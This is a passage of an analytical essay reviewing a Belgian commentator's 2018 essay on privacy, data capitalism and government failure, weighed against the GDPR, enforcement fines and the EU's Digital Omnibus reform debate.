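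The contrast is slightly too favourable to friends and families. A teenager at home or a new colleague in a close-knit office has little say in the unwritten rules and may find them harder to escape than Facebook's. Still, people who know each other can usually see who is breaking a rule and complain to that person.

Caudron gives the example of photographs taken at office parties. Colleagues at a party share some understanding of what is fit for outsiders to see, but Instagram constantly invites its users to post pictures and so helps to set expectations that colleagues used to set themselves. According to Caudron, people put more photographs of drunken colleagues online because Instagram tempts them to, not because they have carefully considered whether this is appropriate. They go on behaving as if they were still among colleagues, and may be breaking privacy law without realising it.

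Caudron is right about the law. In 2003, years before Instagram existed, the EU's Court of Justice held that data protection rules applied to a Swedish parish volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a public web page and mentioned that one of them had injured her foot.

Caudron refers to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum for the word "context", his term for the setting that shapes these expectations. She argues that information flows properly when it follows the norms of the setting in which people shared it. A patient's diagnosis may go to a specialist, for instance, but not to the patient's employer. Her theory suits the party example better than Caudron's own definition, because it draws attention to the colleague in the picture, whom he hardly considers. The person with the phone took away that colleague's freedom to decide before Instagram was involved. The self-reliance Caudron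 recommended in 2012 would do some good here, since anyone who stops to think can ask the colleague first.

### Four groups of actors

Caudron sees the privacy debate as being about a game whose players have different interests and unequal power to pursue them. He sorts the players into four groups and dislikes the usual names for most of them.

Caudron expects nothing from those who seek maximum profit, whom people call "the economy" or "the market", an example of the reification he attacks earlier in the essay. He says the logic of their business is by definition opposed to any concern for privacy, and that some go further and present privacy as an evil. He quotes a claim that Belgium risks getting bogged down in endless discussions about privacy while it craves digitalisation. He replies that nobody has backed this up, and that real innovation would be technology that does not erode privacy.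 This reply is hard to reconcile with "by definition", because it assumes that a company could make such technology and presumably sell it. Geert Mareels, in the next chapter of the same volume, suggests paying ten euros for an app "so as not to be sold yourself". The conflict Caudron describes comes from one way of making money, even if it is the dominant one.

He calls members of the next group, "the consumers", unknowing producers, because their behaviour supplies the raw material of data capitalism. A recent survey gives some support to the word "unknowing", though it covers employees rather than consumers. Baijens (2026), in *Nieuwe technologie verhoogt efficiëntie maar ook stress*, reports that researchers at KU Leuven questioned more than 2,800 employees in the Belgian metal and textile industries. Only 25% knew what their employer did with the data it collected, yet 90% believed that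 their privacy was respected. Manual workers and people with less education knew less than others about how their data was used, and their employers collected more of it. The trust may be justified in many firms, since an employer can handle data decently without explaining how, but these workers have little basis for judging whether it does.

Caudron argues that others have to step in because the profit-seekers hold almost all the power over these producers. He looks first to those who shape how the public understands things. News media should supply information, schools should teach people how to turn it into understanding, and cultural organisations should notice what is going on and show why it matters. He finds schools too short of money and too fond of gadgets to do this. Civil-society organisations, he says, would rather listen to enthusiasts who preach salvation through technology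 than give critics a platform. When they do discuss the harm, they avoid asking who profits and leave everything to the end user ("Let's detox", he writes in English). His complaint that critics are denied a platform is a little odd, since a think tank published the essay and he has columns in MO* and De Tijd.

That leaves governments, which are supposed to ensure that one player's dominance still gives the others a chance. They can do this only if they are independent of private interests, and Caudron says there is overwhelming evidence that they hardly ever are, though he cites none. In his account, politicians pursue votes and power, lack the courage to slow things down until they understand them, and usually act on what lobbyists have told them.

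His other argument about governments is better. States want to watch their citizens, and companies that collect data are willing to help. So even if politicians learned to stand up to business, they would still have a reason to let the data collection continue. Caudron concludes that they must also think differently about how far they may restrict civil liberties.

### The state secretary and the advisers

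In Belgium, Caudron criticizes Philippe De Backer, the state secretary responsible for privacy. He writes that De Backer's policy note would cause alarm in a society that took liberal democracy seriously, because it does not correct the imbalance between data-hungry companies and civil society. He would also expect the minister for the digital agenda to have some advisers without an economic stake in the matter. "Fortunately we do like some illusions," he adds. He neither quotes the note nor names an adviser, so readers have to take his word for both.

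Other records from the period partly support him. According to De Kamer, the lower house of the Belgian parliament, De Backer was state secretary for privacy, the North Sea and combating social fraud. Fraud inspectors find people by comparing personal data, so De Backer presumably had to both encourage and restrain that practice. In another debate in De Kamer, a member objected that the new data protection authority would get more tasks than the Privacy Commission it replaced, but no more money.

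The IT magazine Computable reported in 2017 that De Backer had refused to let the commission's inspectors search companies' computer systems without permission from an investigating judge. This weakened the regulator, but someone as wary of the state as Caudron might have welcomed the judicial check on a government body.

Shortly before the new European privacy rules began to apply, De Backer told Visterin, Computable's editor-in-chief, that they were a move towards a single European digital market, and he was sure the results would justify the work. A single market is one of the rules' official aims, but it is telling that a state secretary for privacy mentioned it so early in his answer.

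Caudron's proposals are modest. He wants the ministers for the economy and the digital agenda, not only the privacy minister, to explain why they do not stop the erosion of privacy. As a first step, he would change who sits on their advisory bodies. He thinks even this has little chance of reversing policy.

### Users in 2012 and in 2018

Mechant reports that in *Niet leuk?* Caudron preferred self-reliant users to stricter laws. The 2018 essay describes users as the players least able to understand the rules of the game or its effects on their lives. It argues that they therefore most deserve the other players' solidarity, and that governments have a duty to protect their interests.

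Caudron does not mention the book in 2018 or say that he has changed his mind, so this is only a comparison of two texts. "Let's detox" is a joke about people who make users responsible for everything, and a reader could have aimed it at *Niet leuk?*. He now admits that users help to destroy their own privacy but doubts that they are to blame. Legally, they have agreed to the conditions of use, but he says companies such as Facebook also take data in ways those conditions do not mention, so users cannot have agreed to them.

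Media literacy still matters to Caudron, but he now treats it as part of what schools and other institutions owe citizens, whereas in 2012 he put more weight on what individuals could do with it. He also still distrusts governments, which is awkward because he gives the state the job of protecting users and then explains why the state does not want it. He concludes that the debate is more necessary than ever, and harder than ever to conduct in a balanced way.

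### The GDPR as a test

Caudron thinks lobbying decides digital policy, but his 2018 essay does not mention the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which counts against that view. The European Parliament approved the regulation in April 2016, and it applied from 25 May 2018. It gives people the right to see the data an organisation holds about them and, in many cases, to have it erased. Authorities can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules.

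Paul De Hert, a law professor in Brussels, had already said that as a lawyer he saw no reason for such pessimism, at a colloquium recorded in the Belgische Senaat's *De impact van de nieuwe technologieën op onze privacy en de gegevensbescherming* (2016). Privacy is in the Belgian constitution and the EU's charter of rights, while the economic interests opposed to it have much weaker protection there. Citizens could also get free help from the Privacy Commission against a "Goliath". But Christine Defraigne, president of the Senate, had just told the same audience that an appeal court had overturned a Brussels ruling against Facebook, and that for the moment Belgian courts could not protect citizens from privacy violations by foreign companies. Caudron's pessimism is about whether anyone will enforce the rights De Hert described.

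Mareels, who had worked with these rules in government, took a position between the two. He thought the GDPR's greatest merit was that it should apply in the same way across Europe, so that companies could no longer choose the most lenient country. He was thinking of Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters and where, he said, the regulator saw its first task as keeping them happy. But he also thought lobbyists had made sure that companies could live with the law. It relies mostly on firms checking themselves, and a citizen has to notice that something is wrong, complain, wait for an investigation and then hope for compensation. He wanted authorities to inspect companies without waiting for a complaint. He was somewhat too gloomy about this, since Computable had reported that the new rules would give Belgium inspectors who could enter companies.

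He also doubted that fines would hurt. His example was Google's 2.4 billion euro fine, which he put at half its annual profit and a tenth of its turnover. That fine was for breaking competition law, and his proportions are much too high, since Google's parent company had a turnover of about 90 billion dollars in 2016. The fine was therefore a smaller burden than he suggested, which strengthens his point.

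The Irish regulator has since become stricter. In 2023 it fined Facebook's parent company, Meta, 1.2 billion euros. In May 2025 it fined TikTok 530 million euros, mainly because the company had not shown that Europeans' data was adequately protected when staff in China accessed it. TikTok said it would appeal. The German news site netzpolitik.org also lists, on its topic page *Digitaler Omnibus*, a 2026 report of a record fine for a Microsoft subsidiary over sensitive data from Grindr, a gay dating app. Mareels had feared that such large fines would remain hypothetical. They are now being imposed, but TikTok's was well under 1% of its parent company's yearly revenue, so he may still be right about how much they hurt.

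In Belgium, an opinion piece in Computable later called it an open secret that things were going wrong inside the data protection authority. In the KU Leuven survey, eight years after the GDPR began to apply, only 30% of the workers said they could consult their own data, although the regulation gives all of them that right.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and other digital laws. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, describes it as an attempt to cut compliance costs, with promised savings of 5 billion euros by 2029. One proposal would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that some information would no longer count as personal for a company unable to identify the people concerned. The GDPR's rights apply only to personal data, so they would not have covered that information when such a company held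 it.

The member states rejected that change. The position they settled on 21 October 2026 for the negotiations with Parliament keeps the existing definition, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. But they want to make it easier to train AI on personal data. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents the whole position as simplification, while Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, sums it up as more AI training and less data protection. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a site that scores them by their effect on privacy.

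Caudron would recognise a reform of privacy law promoted as a way to lower costs for business. But in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv complains that the member states are backing away from simplifying the GDPR and have taken a step in entirely the wrong direction. Business lobbyists can evidently lose on a point they care about, which Caudron's account of politics does not allow for.

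The dispute has also shown that the weaker players can use the law themselves. Uber drivers have used their right to see their data to defend their rights as workers, as netzpolitik.org notes in its November 2026 report on a study by the European Trade Union Institute. According to the study, the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights. Caudron saw users mainly as people others should protect, and said little about what they could do together once they had a right to invoke.

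### What the law cannot reach

Mareels wanted a stricter GDPR but doubted that any law could stop the flow of personal data. One difficulty is that a firm may pass on personal data if the person consents, but few people can refuse an employer or insurer who gives them a fitness tracker. He therefore wanted a law or a collective labour agreement to forbid passing health data to anyone except the person concerned and their doctor or hospital. Caudron takes a similar view of unequal power but never proposes a definite rule.

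Caudron and Mareels differ in a similar way in their remarks on the navigation app Waze. Caudron objects to a traffic expert's claim that hiding data was impossible in 2017, and says he seriously doubts the man's understanding of privacy. Mareels quotes Waze's privacy statement, in which the company reserves the right to record the advertisements users look at and their communications with other people. This shows drivers that the app collects more than it needs to find a traffic jam.

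The other difficulty Mareels raises is that people like personalised services and like not having to give the government the same information twice. He points out that public bodies that share data can pay a study grant to everyone entitled to it, not just to those clever enough to apply. Caudron writes about state data collection only as surveillance and does not consider this benefit, though it goes to some of the people with the least power.

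Mareels suggests that individuals share as little as possible and occasionally confuse the profilers. He once confused them by accident, when he and a woman unknowingly swapped supermarket loyalty cards for six months and he began to receive advertisements for sanitary towels.
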